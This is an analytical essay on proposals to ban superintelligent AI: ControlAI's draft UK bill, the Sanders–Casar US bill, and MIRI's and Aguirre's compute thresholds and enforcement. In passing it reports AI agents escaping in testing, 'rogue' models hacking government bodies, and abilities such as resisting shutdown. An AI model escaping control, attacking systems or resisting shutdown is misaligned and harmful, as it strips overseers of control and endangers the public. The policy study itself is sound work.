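Narayan's explanation gave the government a reason to reject a ban. All the incidents arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and he argued that existing security measures and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. If he is right, the remedy is better security, which the government was already funding. He listed £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. Supporters of a ban thought the incidents showed that companies were losing control of their systems. Narayan accepted part of their case, warning of a significant risk to public safety if AI advanced faster than the techniques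 for controlling it.

On the day Sobel spoke, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, asking him to change his mind and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, lists among the signatories 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and politicians from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

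One of those who signed was Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister. On the date of the letter, he also asked the government a written question about international regulation of superintelligence. Lord Wood replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September that Britain would keep regulating most AI "at the point of use" through existing regulators (*Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), so a medical regulator looks at AI in hospitals and a financial regulator looks at AI in banks. Under that approach, nobody would be responsible for stopping a company from building a dangerous system, which is the only thing Sobel's bill is about.

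Narayan gave a stranger reason at the Labour Party conference that autumn. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, he said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. It lacked the data centres to build one, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to train a large language model there, so he saw no point in "doing a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is not a ban, and a developer who licenses everything breaks no rule.

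In other statements, Narayan did not rule out intervention. On 23 September he told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration (Narayan, 2026). In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and spoke of crossing the threshold into the age of superintelligence. Ten months earlier he had described superintelligence as a subject of considerable debate and uncertainty.

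Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for Friday 13 November. On a Friday, a bill of this kind waits behind other members' bills, and if time runs out, a single MP can block it by objecting. Supporters also used other routes. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to call for limits on superintelligence in a Commons debate on 26 October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). He then secured a debate for 19 November, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described as the first on the subject in the main chamber.

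Byrne's committee published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for Growth*, in mid-November. Two weeks later Burnham announced four principles close to the report's to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should be a force for good. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles during the G20 presidency. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

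None of the four principles is a ban. Companies would have to accept outside checks, but those that passed could continue their work. The announcement committed the government to passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and to an amendment of its own about whether the new rules should cover government services. It did not include Sobel's amendment on shutting down data centres.

### The American bill

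The American bill had no campaign of this length behind it in Congress. *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting The Hill, reports that Sanders and Casar called for a permanent ban on 3 September, citing recent hackings by "rogue" models. They unveiled the legislation on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

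Sanders and Casar would ban more than ControlAI would, and sooner, because their definition covers less capable systems. They would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor the most capable systems, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

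| | ControlAI's draft for the UK | Sanders and Casar's summary |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that could overpower or evade the state's own authorities | AI that matches people across many tasks, or that could disempower humanity |
| Other advanced AI | Precautions against dangerous skills | A pause until the new department is working |
| Enforcement | Home secretary, who may delegate | New Cabinet-level department with an expert advisory board |
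| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons |
| Companies | Fines linked to turnover, and loss of the system | "Corporate death penalty" |
| Other countries | Duty to seek a treaty | Policy of seeking agreements, backed by export controls |

The sponsors do not explain the corporate death penalty in their summary. The phrase usually means that the state dissolves a company or withdraws its right to do business. ControlAI's draft is much more specific about how an inspector or a court would proceed.

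The two bills also appeal to different audiences. ControlAI's definition and its choice of the home secretary to run the system make superintelligence a matter of national security, which helps a Labour MP find Conservative supporters. Sanders and Casar announced their bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control, according to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026). That language fits Sanders's long-standing politics but is less likely to attract Republicans, and Casar's later turn to a "skinny bill" suggests it did not.

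### What the signatures are worth

The fullest attempt to measure ControlAI's success in Britain is an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, which found its outreach highly cost-effective. It compared campaigns by number of signatories, time taken to gather them, staff involved and initial advantages. ControlAI's 125 signatories came from more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it went on to sign. That figure leaves out people who signed without a meeting.

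The two assessors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The assessors disclosed all this and published their figures so that others could check them.

The comparison between the campaigns is less favourable if only MPs are counted, and it is the elected Commons that decides whether a government bill survives. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which cannot pass a law like Sobel's for the whole country. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs.

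| Campaign | Aim | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

By this measure ControlAI recruited at the same pace as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. The comparison is unfair to ControlAI in some respects. The People's Pledge started when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. Friends of the Earth ran The Big Ask with more than 100 staff. That campaign counted signatures on an early day motion, a formal expression of opinion that MPs can sign at almost no political risk. ControlAI was asking about something most MPs had never heard of.

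In February 2026, a reader of Alfour's essay on the Overton window made the simpler objection that getting 35 of the 650 MPs to sign something critical of AI might not be very hard. The reader had counted 35 MPs among the 112 signatories at the time, and noticed that an unrelated early day motion from the same month already had 33. The reader also searched for what five of the MPs had said about AI, and found that only Ben Lake had spoken about superintelligence. The others had said nothing, or had talked about deepfakes or the effect of data centres on the climate. The reader gave the Lords debates little weight too, because peers discuss several subjects every working day and have little power.

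Alfour replied that the essay was meant only to show that the experts' warnings about the Overton window had been wrong, not to report on ControlAI's impact. He added that the reader had overlooked the briefings and the two debates. The reader admitted overlooking the debates but still found the evidence thin, given that Alfour had used it to criticise everyone who chose a different approach. The head of a French organisation that does similar work disagreed and called the result impressive.

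Later events partly support each of them. Lake, the one MP the reader found speaking on the subject, went on to lead the debate in the Commons chamber, and Sobel introduced the bill. Two committed MPs are enough for Alfour's argument that lawmakers would listen, but they are far from a majority.

The September letter is better evidence of support than the original statement because its signatories went further, endorsing a particular bill to ban superintelligence against the government's wishes. More than 70 people signed it, about three-quarters of the number at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, although they may not all be the same people. This suggests that much of the support was real, and that most of it survived the move from "binding regulation" to a ban.

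The assessors also found that between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with companies and other groups on the industry's side, and about one with ControlAI. The assessors note that these figures do not show that the meetings got the industry what it wanted. ControlAI had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers, who are easier to reach and can sign letters, table amendments and introduce bills, but cannot give a bill the time it needs to pass.

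### The campaign and the incidents

ControlAI had more than 100 signatories, two Lords debates, an amendment and a complete draft bill before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, so the escape did not cause these results. Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support, and Sobel worked with it on the amendment. The subject had little public attention at the time, so it is hard to see who else could have caused them.

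The government's position hardly moved in that period. Most of the change came after July, and ministers attributed it to other causes. Narayan's September statement was about the incidents. When Byrne asked Burnham about AI at the Liaison Committee, the prime minister said that the AI Security Institute, other leaders and conversations with AI companies had prompted his intervention. Some of the companies had told him that governments needed to act. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. Burnham quoted a letter he had received from the institute the day before, which reported that companies were now using AI to build their next models. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

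The prime minister's account isn't conclusive, because he has reasons to credit official experts rather than a group whose bill he has declined to support. But other evidence supports it. Breese traces the public's sudden interest in superintelligence to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, and to reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. On 14 September the parliamentary committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI law. *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (The News International, 2026) linked that call to public alarm about extinction. The committee wanted a general system of oversight, and its demand was separate from Sobel's.

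In the United States, ControlAI had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff by May 2026. It had briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, over about nine months, but it had far less organised support than in Britain. American legislators still proposed a ban in the same month as British legislators, and theirs was broader. The incidents were apparently enough to produce a bill without a large campaign. This comparison is rough and cannot settle the question, because Sanders was already a critic of the technology industry and some of the briefings may have reached his colleagues.

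ControlAI's contribution is easier to see in the form of the British response. When the incidents came, Sobel had a 42-section bill that ControlAI had finished two months earlier, and dozens of lawmakers had already heard the argument. Without this preparation, an MP who wanted to respond in September would probably have asked for an inquiry or stricter security rules. The preparation fits Kingdon's advice to have a solution ready well, but Burnham chose a different solution, based on independent checks and transparency.

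### What progress towards a law would look like

More signatures and debates would not show that a ban is getting closer, because politicians can sign and debate without offending anybody important. Changes in how ministers talk would not show it either. Narayan now speaks confidently about superintelligence, and Burnham calls self-improving AI a "dangerous tipping point", but both were offering something other than a ban when they spoke.

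The earliest test in Britain is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. If ministers accept Sobel's shutdown power, or write their own version, Parliament will have enacted one of the campaign's proposals, though not a ban. If they pass the bill without it, the campaign will have lost the legislation that was easiest to amend. A recorded vote would also be informative, particularly if Labour MPs defied their party whips to support the amendment, since they would be taking a risk that they did not take by signing a letter.

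For the ban to progress, the government would have to put a bill in its own programme or give Sobel's bill enough time. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got a climate bill into the government's programme in 18 months, at a time when scientists and all the main parties already accepted that climate change was a problem. ControlAI had been working for about 21 months when the government turned Sobel down. A public consultation on how to define superintelligence would be an earlier sign of progress, because officials rarely spend months on the wording of a law that ministers have ruled out.

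In Washington, a Republican co-sponsor or a committee hearing on the bill would mean more than another prominent Democrat's support. The narrower bill Casar wants, aimed only at AI that improves itself, may get further, and politicians in both countries seem to be converging on that subject. ControlAI's draft treats automated AI research as a serious crime, and Burnham gives the same process as his reason for the Manchester Compact. If governments agree to limit that process and let inspectors check, they will have adopted one of the central rules in the prohibition plans, even if nobody calls it a ban. But if the compact contains only the four principles, companies could sign it and go on using AI to build their next models.

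## How precise the rules are

A company can tell from MIRI's treaty whether it may train a particular model, but not from ControlAI's draft bill, which names computing power as something to control without giving a figure. This is partly because the texts have different purposes. The treaty is a worked example, and engineers can test a design only if it contains numbers. The bill can leave them out because, if it became an Act, a minister could add numbers and later change them without asking Parliament for a new Act.

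Aguirre thinks precision matters most for the kinds of AI development that governments should prohibit rather than manage. In *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human, he says prohibitions need definitions "as crisp as possible" and practical ways to check and enforce them. General-purpose systems of the kind that already exist will always involve grey areas, so he relies on strong institutions to manage them. His numerical limits are therefore meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, while licences and legal liability cover most AI below that level.

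### Limits a thousand times apart

MIRI's treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Aguirre's example limit is 10^27. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other treaty proposals, with thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Tolga Bilge, who also co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, proposes that only a joint international laboratory could work above 10^23 and nobody could work above 2.5 × 10^25. Existing laws are less strict, and their thresholds are higher than most of these. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models above 10^26.

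Neither MIRI nor Aguirre claims to know where the danger starts, and the thousandfold difference between their limits on computation does not reflect a disagreement about it. Aguirre set his limit above the computation used to train any system at the time, and calls it a backstop. He accepts that a limit on computation is unlikely to prevent dangerous human-level systems unless it is quite low, so his plan also makes developers liable for the harm such systems do.

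MIRI's plan relies more on its limit on training compute, which is a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, probably needed. A training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. In a forum post explaining the choice, MIRI compares AI developers to somebody driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, who ought to brake hard. MIRI's team would prefer to limit abilities directly, but developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it.

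The team also considered a higher limit, which inspectors could enforce more easily because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI gave ease of enforcement little weight. It also isn't trying to freeze AI at its present level, though it thinks someone mainly worried about unemployment might reasonably want a limit low enough to do that.

Aguirre adds a second limit, on how fast a model may run, and suggests 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do at full speed. MIRI's proposal has no such limit because it would let people keep using existing models. A speed limit also covers some computation done after training, which a training limit misses.

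### One training run under each plan

Training a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, probably two or three times as much as GPT-4 needed, would take 58 days on 10,000 H100 chips running perfectly. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI training and hardware, reports in *Trends in AI* that the largest known data centre in November 2026 had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. That data centre could in theory finish the training in about nine hours.

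| Document | What it fixes | A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's 2023 paper | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, except in an international laboratory | Illegal for a company, at 50 times the limit |
| MIRI's example agreement | Ban above 10^24, with inspectors' approval needed above 10^22 | Illegal, at 50 times the limit |
| ControlAI's brief for governments | Licence needed above 10^25 | Legal with a licence |
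| Aguirre's example | Ban above 10^27, with registration above 10^25 | Legal once registered, at a twentieth of the limit |
| ControlAI's draft UK bill | Compute named as a precursor, with no figure | Depends on abilities and on the developer's intentions |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Superintelligence defined by abilities | Depends on abilities, and on what the pause covers |

Under MIRI's treaty, the company could not avoid the limits by starting from a model trained before the agreement. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models, and the company's plan would use 500 times that amount. Calculating with less precise numbers would not lower the total either, because the treaty counts the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. The company could still do the run legally if the technical body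 authorised it, which the body may do, under its supervision, for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

Aguirre's rules look simpler but need more bookkeeping. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define a model's training compute as all the compute that could have influenced it, including compute used to prepare its data. If the company trained its model on text written by a larger AI, the larger AI's training would count as well. If that AI had taken 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, its training and the company's run would each be legal alone, but together they would slightly exceed the limit of 10^27 FLOP. Compute spent on trial models that people looked at and discarded does not count.

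The company would also need continuing permission to use its chips. Aguirre would require regular approval from a remote "governor" for chips with a combined speed of 10^18 operations a second or more, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s does about 10^19. If the finished model was highly capable, general and autonomous, the national regulator would have to approve a safety plan before training began. So even under Aguirre's plan, whether the run was legal would depend partly on the model's abilities, but a company that exceeded 10^27 operations could not get around that limit by describing the model as harmless.

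In Britain, the company's lawyers would have much more to argue about. Under ControlAI's draft, a charge of recklessness could depend on whether the run had materially improved one of the listed dangerous skills. An improvement is material if somebody with expertise in testing AI would consider it meaningful. Each side would bring its own expert, and nobody has a reliable way to measure such skills. Ministers may write numerical thresholds into the regulations, but a court would treat reaching one as evidence of a material improvement, not proof.

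The same ControlAI draft sets out procedures and punishments precisely, but leaves experts and courts to decide what the crime covers. Concealing information from the regulator carries up to two years in prison. Ministers must tell Parliament which dangers their precautions are meant to address and how each precaution would help, and must review that statement at least every six months.

### How a number ages

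Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the company's model would need only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP after four years, and the company could then train it without breaking MIRI's original ban.

A threefold yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability is now towards the low end of the estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of between three and four times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall at several times a year, and possibly ten or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published a month after the treaty, matched estimates of training compute with scores on an index of AI ability, then measured how quickly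 the compute needed to reach each score fell. The median fall was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was about 60. Its author expects a fall of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

| Yearly fall | Computation needed after four years | Time until the run fits under MIRI's ban (10^24) | Time until it needs no inspection (10^22) |
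|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 years 7 months | 7 years 9 months |
| 10 times | 5 × 10^21 | 1 year 8 months | 3 years 8 months |
| 20 times | 3 × 10^20 | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 10 months |
| 60 times | 4 × 10^18 | 11 months | 2 years 1 month |

The higher rates are probably too high to project over four years. They measure how quickly developers match an existing ability, and developers may tune newer models to the tests or train them on leaked questions. Some of the computation has also moved from training to running the model. But even at ten times a year, the limit would stop working within one parliamentary term.

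At 20 times a year, one H100 could train the model in less than four days by the fourth year. A commenter on MIRI's post thinks superintelligence itself might need only 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on one such chip. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, and the commenter argues that a plan should not depend on enforcing one.

MIRI's ban on research could slow the fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, but only once the agreement had started. MIRI imagined a delay of one or two years. If the computation needed falls 20-fold each year, 10^24 FLOP would by then do the work of between 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP at the time of drafting. The higher figure is close to the largest known training run. So although MIRI deliberately set the limit below the best models of 2025, it could allow models about as good as those when it took effect.

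That largest known run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, which still listed it as the largest in September 2026, puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times MIRI's limit and half of Aguirre's. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace somebody should have passed Aguirre's limit of 10^27 around the end of 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will do so before June 2027, and notes that companies often keep the figures secret. Some company may therefore have exceeded the limit already without saying so.

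Aguirre expected his limit to become outdated. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and says a limit would not be useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. By the estimates above, their efficiency is improving faster than that.

### Who may change the numbers

Most drafts allow the limit to be revised. Under Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the limit would have to drop by two-thirds between annual meetings to stay as strict, or by 95% if the computation fell 20-fold. Scholefield and colleagues report that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who have studied these thresholds, think regulators should revise them as often as every couple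 of months.

MIRI's plan allows quick revisions to the limit, since the director of its technical body can act without waiting for the council. Aguirre's international agency could also revise the limit, though he suggests raising it only if developers can offer something like a mathematical guarantee of safety. The EU's AI Act sets a figure and lets officials change it later. ControlAI's draft leaves ministers to set the figure.

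Regulators can lower a compute threshold only so far. MIRI set its lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. Inspectors also could not supervise everyone who owns a few powerful chips. A regulator could avoid constant revision by defining the limit as a share of the largest training run so far. That may suit a disclosure rule, which is supposed to follow the leading companies, but a ban defined that way would loosen whenever somebody trained a larger model.

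### When readers take an example for a proposal

Readers can mistake a proposal's example numbers for recommendations. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a small American company, published a report for the US State Department that proposed licences for advanced AI and included thresholds for each level of risk. A blogger who summarised it treated the thresholds as recommendations. One of the report's authors replied that they were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", included to show how an agency could calculate a consistent set. The author added that the field was moving so quickly that any real figure might be out of date within months.

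The author pointed out that the report had said this in several places, and that *Time* magazine had described one of the thresholds as an example. The blogger accepted the correction but thought the warning had to appear everywhere a reader might see the numbers alone. Even then, the blogger expected people to treat the numbers as a proposal, and advised authors to use only numbers they would actually choose.

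MIRI has more or less followed that advice, since Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. Even so, a commenter on MIRI's post about the thresholds referred to "your proposal" and noted that its figure was a tenth of the one in EU law and a hundredth of the one in California's. MIRI had written in the post that it was not tied to the numbers.

### Which plans need numbers

Numbers are most useful in a worked example, because they let other people find mistakes. MIRI's treaty sets the limit at 16 H100 chips, so critics can ask whether inspectors would find a cluster of 17. Nobody could check this if the treaty referred only to "small" clusters.

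Negotiators can also borrow a precise definition, even if they change every figure in it. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if the machines holding them exchange data faster than 25 gigabits a second. They chose this speed because it is higher than internet connections outside data centres, so a group of people with ordinary home computers would not accidentally count as a cluster. A drafter starting from scratch might take weeks to notice this problem. MIRI hopes its reasoning will also help officials choose thresholds for existing laws.

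If a plan is meant as a worked example, the objections to precision are manageable. When a number goes out of date, a reader who knows how the authors chose it can calculate a new one. The authors want criticism, as long as it addresses the design and not a figure they would happily change. The Gladstone episode suggests that critics often focus on the figure, so the explanation of how it was chosen needs to be as prominent as the figure itself.

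A bare demand gains almost nothing from including numbers, because it has no design for engineers to test and no text for drafters to borrow. The drawbacks of including them still apply in full. Someone who thinks a limit of 10^24 is too strict and someone who thinks 10^27 is too lax can both sign a sentence that mentions neither. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter named both a length of time and a model, and opponents were still mocking it years later.

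Campaigners who write long plans seem better at tolerating such differences. Aguirre says in a footnote that he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, although he thinks it would need more political will than his own plan. Politicians and celebrities are probably the most likely to split over a number, because they may have to defend it on television.

Choosing how precise to be is hardest for a blueprint, because numbers can make its authors look serious but may also give a legislator a reason to refuse. The commenter who compared MIRI's limit with existing laws warned that critics would call it "outside the policy Overton window". The commenter also suspected that governments had chosen their own thresholds for political convenience, with little safety analysis, and thought their recent retreats from regulation might make a stricter limit easier to defend.

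A law also has to tell people in advance what it forbids. This matters more as the penalty grows, and ControlAI proposes life imprisonment. A developer can count the operations in a training run before starting it, but cannot be sure what the finished model will be able to do. But companies can stop just below a clear limit, or put their money into whatever it does not measure.

ControlAI makes that last point itself. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, argues against banning new data centres in America, saying that companies would respond by improving their algorithms or moving abroad. It cites an estimate that the early language model GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs about $73, though cheaper hardware accounts for some of the difference. Leahy and Alfour would ban superintelligence itself and regulate the things that lead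 to it, as the draft bill does. Even their proposal for export controls applies to countries that build data centres "above a certain level", without specifying the level.

This is a good reason not to define superintelligence by computation, but a weaker reason to set no computation figure at all. ControlAI could have copied the EU, whose law contains a starting figure that officials can change, and used the 10^25 FLOP in its own brief. A company planning our run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then have known that it needed permission, and MPs would have known roughly which companies they were voting to regulate. The bill's supporters would have had to defend the figure in the Commons, but ministers will have to defend one anyway if they ever write the regulations.

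## How the plans answer the charge that they are infeasible

Someone can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still think none of these plans would work. Some objections are about what presidents will sign, and designing a better plan cannot change that. Others are claims about chips and algorithms that engineers can check.

### Getting governments to agree

When Astral Codex Ten introduced Plan A, some readers objected that it was politically infeasible. One called it a work of fantasy because it assumes that the United States makes only good decisions. The same reader thought that only a right-wing president whom the left also trusted could make the deal with China, and that he would have to do so within three or four years.

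A commenter on MIRI's agreement asked why a superpower would sign away power it could never regain. The commenter pointed out that the Soviet Union rejected international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War, even when the Americans offered to give up their own.

One of the agreement's authors replied that the withdrawal terms were outside the team's expertise and that governments would have to negotiate them. But the author also thought the commenter was imagining the wrong situation, since MIRI wrote the draft for a world where some leaders are already very worried and are keeping AI hardware away from countries that stay out. A government in that world could join and get chips to run existing AI, or refuse and risk having other countries disrupt its projects.

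That reply is conditional, and so is MIRI's use of history. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher cited past arms control only to show that governing AI is not a crazy idea. He warned against concluding that an AI treaty would be normal or easy.

Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, is more optimistic. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, he argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so every government could in principle agree to ban it. The argument can persuade only governments that believe nobody could control superintelligence. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call, and he seems to expect the winner of the race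 to be in charge.

Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the risk. But Burnham now talks about a dangerous tipping point and has still chosen guardrails over a ban.

Zvi Mowshowitz has a shorter answer to people who say that America or China would never do it. "Not with that attitude," he writes, adding that anyone who believes this should get to work on an alternative. That is a fair challenge to people who share his fears, but the lack of an alternative does not make Plan A any more likely.

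### Whether one country can start alone

MIRI agrees with its critics that if one country bans superintelligence development, companies elsewhere can continue. It expects a rival to catch up with any country that halts alone. In a post about countries that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI adds that a partial ban could increase the danger by slowing cautious developers and leaving reckless ones in the lead.

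ControlAI and Browne want countries to start alone. Browne would have Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition. ControlAI argues that each country that commits makes worldwide restrictions more likely. This argument suits Britain better than the United States, where a ban would stop the companies that are ahead. Most of the leading companies are based outside Britain, so a British ban would give up little apart from Google DeepMind and would serve mainly as an example.

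When Casar and Sanders unveiled their bill, Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. He answered that letting companies make voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry".

This is a good argument against self-regulation, but it does not answer the objection. If the United States bans an unsafe medicine, American patients are protected even if other countries keep selling it. An American ban on superintelligence would not protect Americans from a superintelligence built in Shenzhen. A better answer is the bill's requirement that the new AI department work with the State Department to seek international agreements. Kokotajlo's view that sacrifices at home would make China take the talks more seriously also supports Casar's position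 better than the comparison with other industries does.

MIRI proposes a coalition that controls the hardware and need not include every country. Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* that hardware is the thing to control because chips, unlike software, are expensive to copy and hard to move across borders. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, they would control almost every step of chip production. American companies design most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, the Dutch firm ASML builds the essential machines, and three Korean and American companies dominate memory production. Countries outside the coalition could not replace their chips as they wore out.

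Members would refuse to import AI services from countries outside the agreement, so that careless foreign companies could not undercut careful ones. MIRI worries about researchers moving abroad, since a few experts could help a rival a great deal. Members would make it a crime for their citizens to assist banned research anywhere, and would pay for former AI developers to move into safer work. A country that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and the others could still act against it afterwards.

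MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that break such rules. North Korea has nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, and with superintelligence one such failure would be enough for disaster. Other countries have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, which suggests that the agreement might have to rely on sabotage too. MIRI accepts that a pause cannot remove the risk entirely unless it covers every country.

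### Getting round the rules

Limits on data centres are useful only while powerful AI needs a lot of chips, and critics say that better algorithms will remove that need. Scher and colleagues accept this, and they explain the problem in more detail than most of their critics do. Steady progress would force regulators to keep lowering the limits, but it would be predictable. A breakthrough might come without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, a gain equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A method other than deep learning might need so few chips that hardware controls would hardly matter.

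MIRI responds by proposing to ban the research as well, and ControlAI by proposing to ban dangerous abilities however little computation they take. Under either plan, inspectors would have to judge what people are working on. When a reader asked how officials would decide which research to ban, one of MIRI's authors replied that the team did not yet have good answers about the details.

MIRI had a better reply to a reader who thought its limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites was too strict. The reader calculated that 16 H100s, running at half their full speed, would need 1,981 years to match the largest known training run, and suggested allowing about 64. One of the authors answered that MIRI was trying to prevent much smaller runs, the size 16 chips could finish in about two years. The reader's arithmetic was correct, but the two disagreed about which training runs are dangerous.

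### What the rules would cost

When ControlAI summarised *A Narrow Path* on a forum in 2024, a commenter argued that the plan's ban on AIs improving other AIs was not worth including. The commenter thought the ban would prevent few dangers that the rest of the plan missed, and that any version would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. They preferred to keep the plan's other three safety conditions and react to problems as they came up.

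ControlAI asked a commenter who thought the rule too onerous whether they still thought so after reading the full policy, which applies only to "found systems" and not to software that people write. ControlAI said the policy covered a very small subset of AI activities and left most harmless software alone.

The commenter then asked whether found systems would include nearly all useful AI, such as ChatGPT, and said that if so the rule was still fairly onerous. They would include ChatGPT, because ControlAI defines a found system as one produced by mathematical optimisation, which is how developers produce a language model's weights. The definition exempts many programs, but it covers the ones AI companies spend their money on.

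How disruptive the rule would be therefore depends mostly on what counts as improving another AI. Miotti's examples would have left most of a company's work alone in 2024, but companies now use AI to build their next models, so the rule would forbid part of what they normally do. This makes the commenter's dilemma harder, because exempting help with programming would make the rule less disruptive but would allow much of what ControlAI wants to stop.

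ControlAI's draft British bill narrows the rule in another way, so that pursuing the automation of AI research is an offence only if done intentionally. The narrower rule would be easier to defend in Parliament, but a company could claim it had only wanted its engineers to work faster.

Other critics worry about the harm to liberty. One Astral Codex Ten reader imagined American immigration agents getting a larger budget to look for illegal data centres, and doubted that they would take much care to avoid mistakes. Another replied that closing a data centre and sending the staff home does less harm than detaining people.

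Scher and colleagues expect that without an agreement, between one and ten people will end up controlling the most powerful technology ever made, and they compare the agreement with that outcome. They suggest that narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency could limit abuse by governments. The comparison will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, because that reader sees new police powers without a danger that would justify them.

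Making a ban less disruptive can also make it easier to break. Scher and colleagues would let data centres keep their chips so that people could go on using today's AI, but they admit that a country that broke the agreement could then move quickly. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories, a country that cheated might need ten years or more to rebuild them.

### How a ban would end

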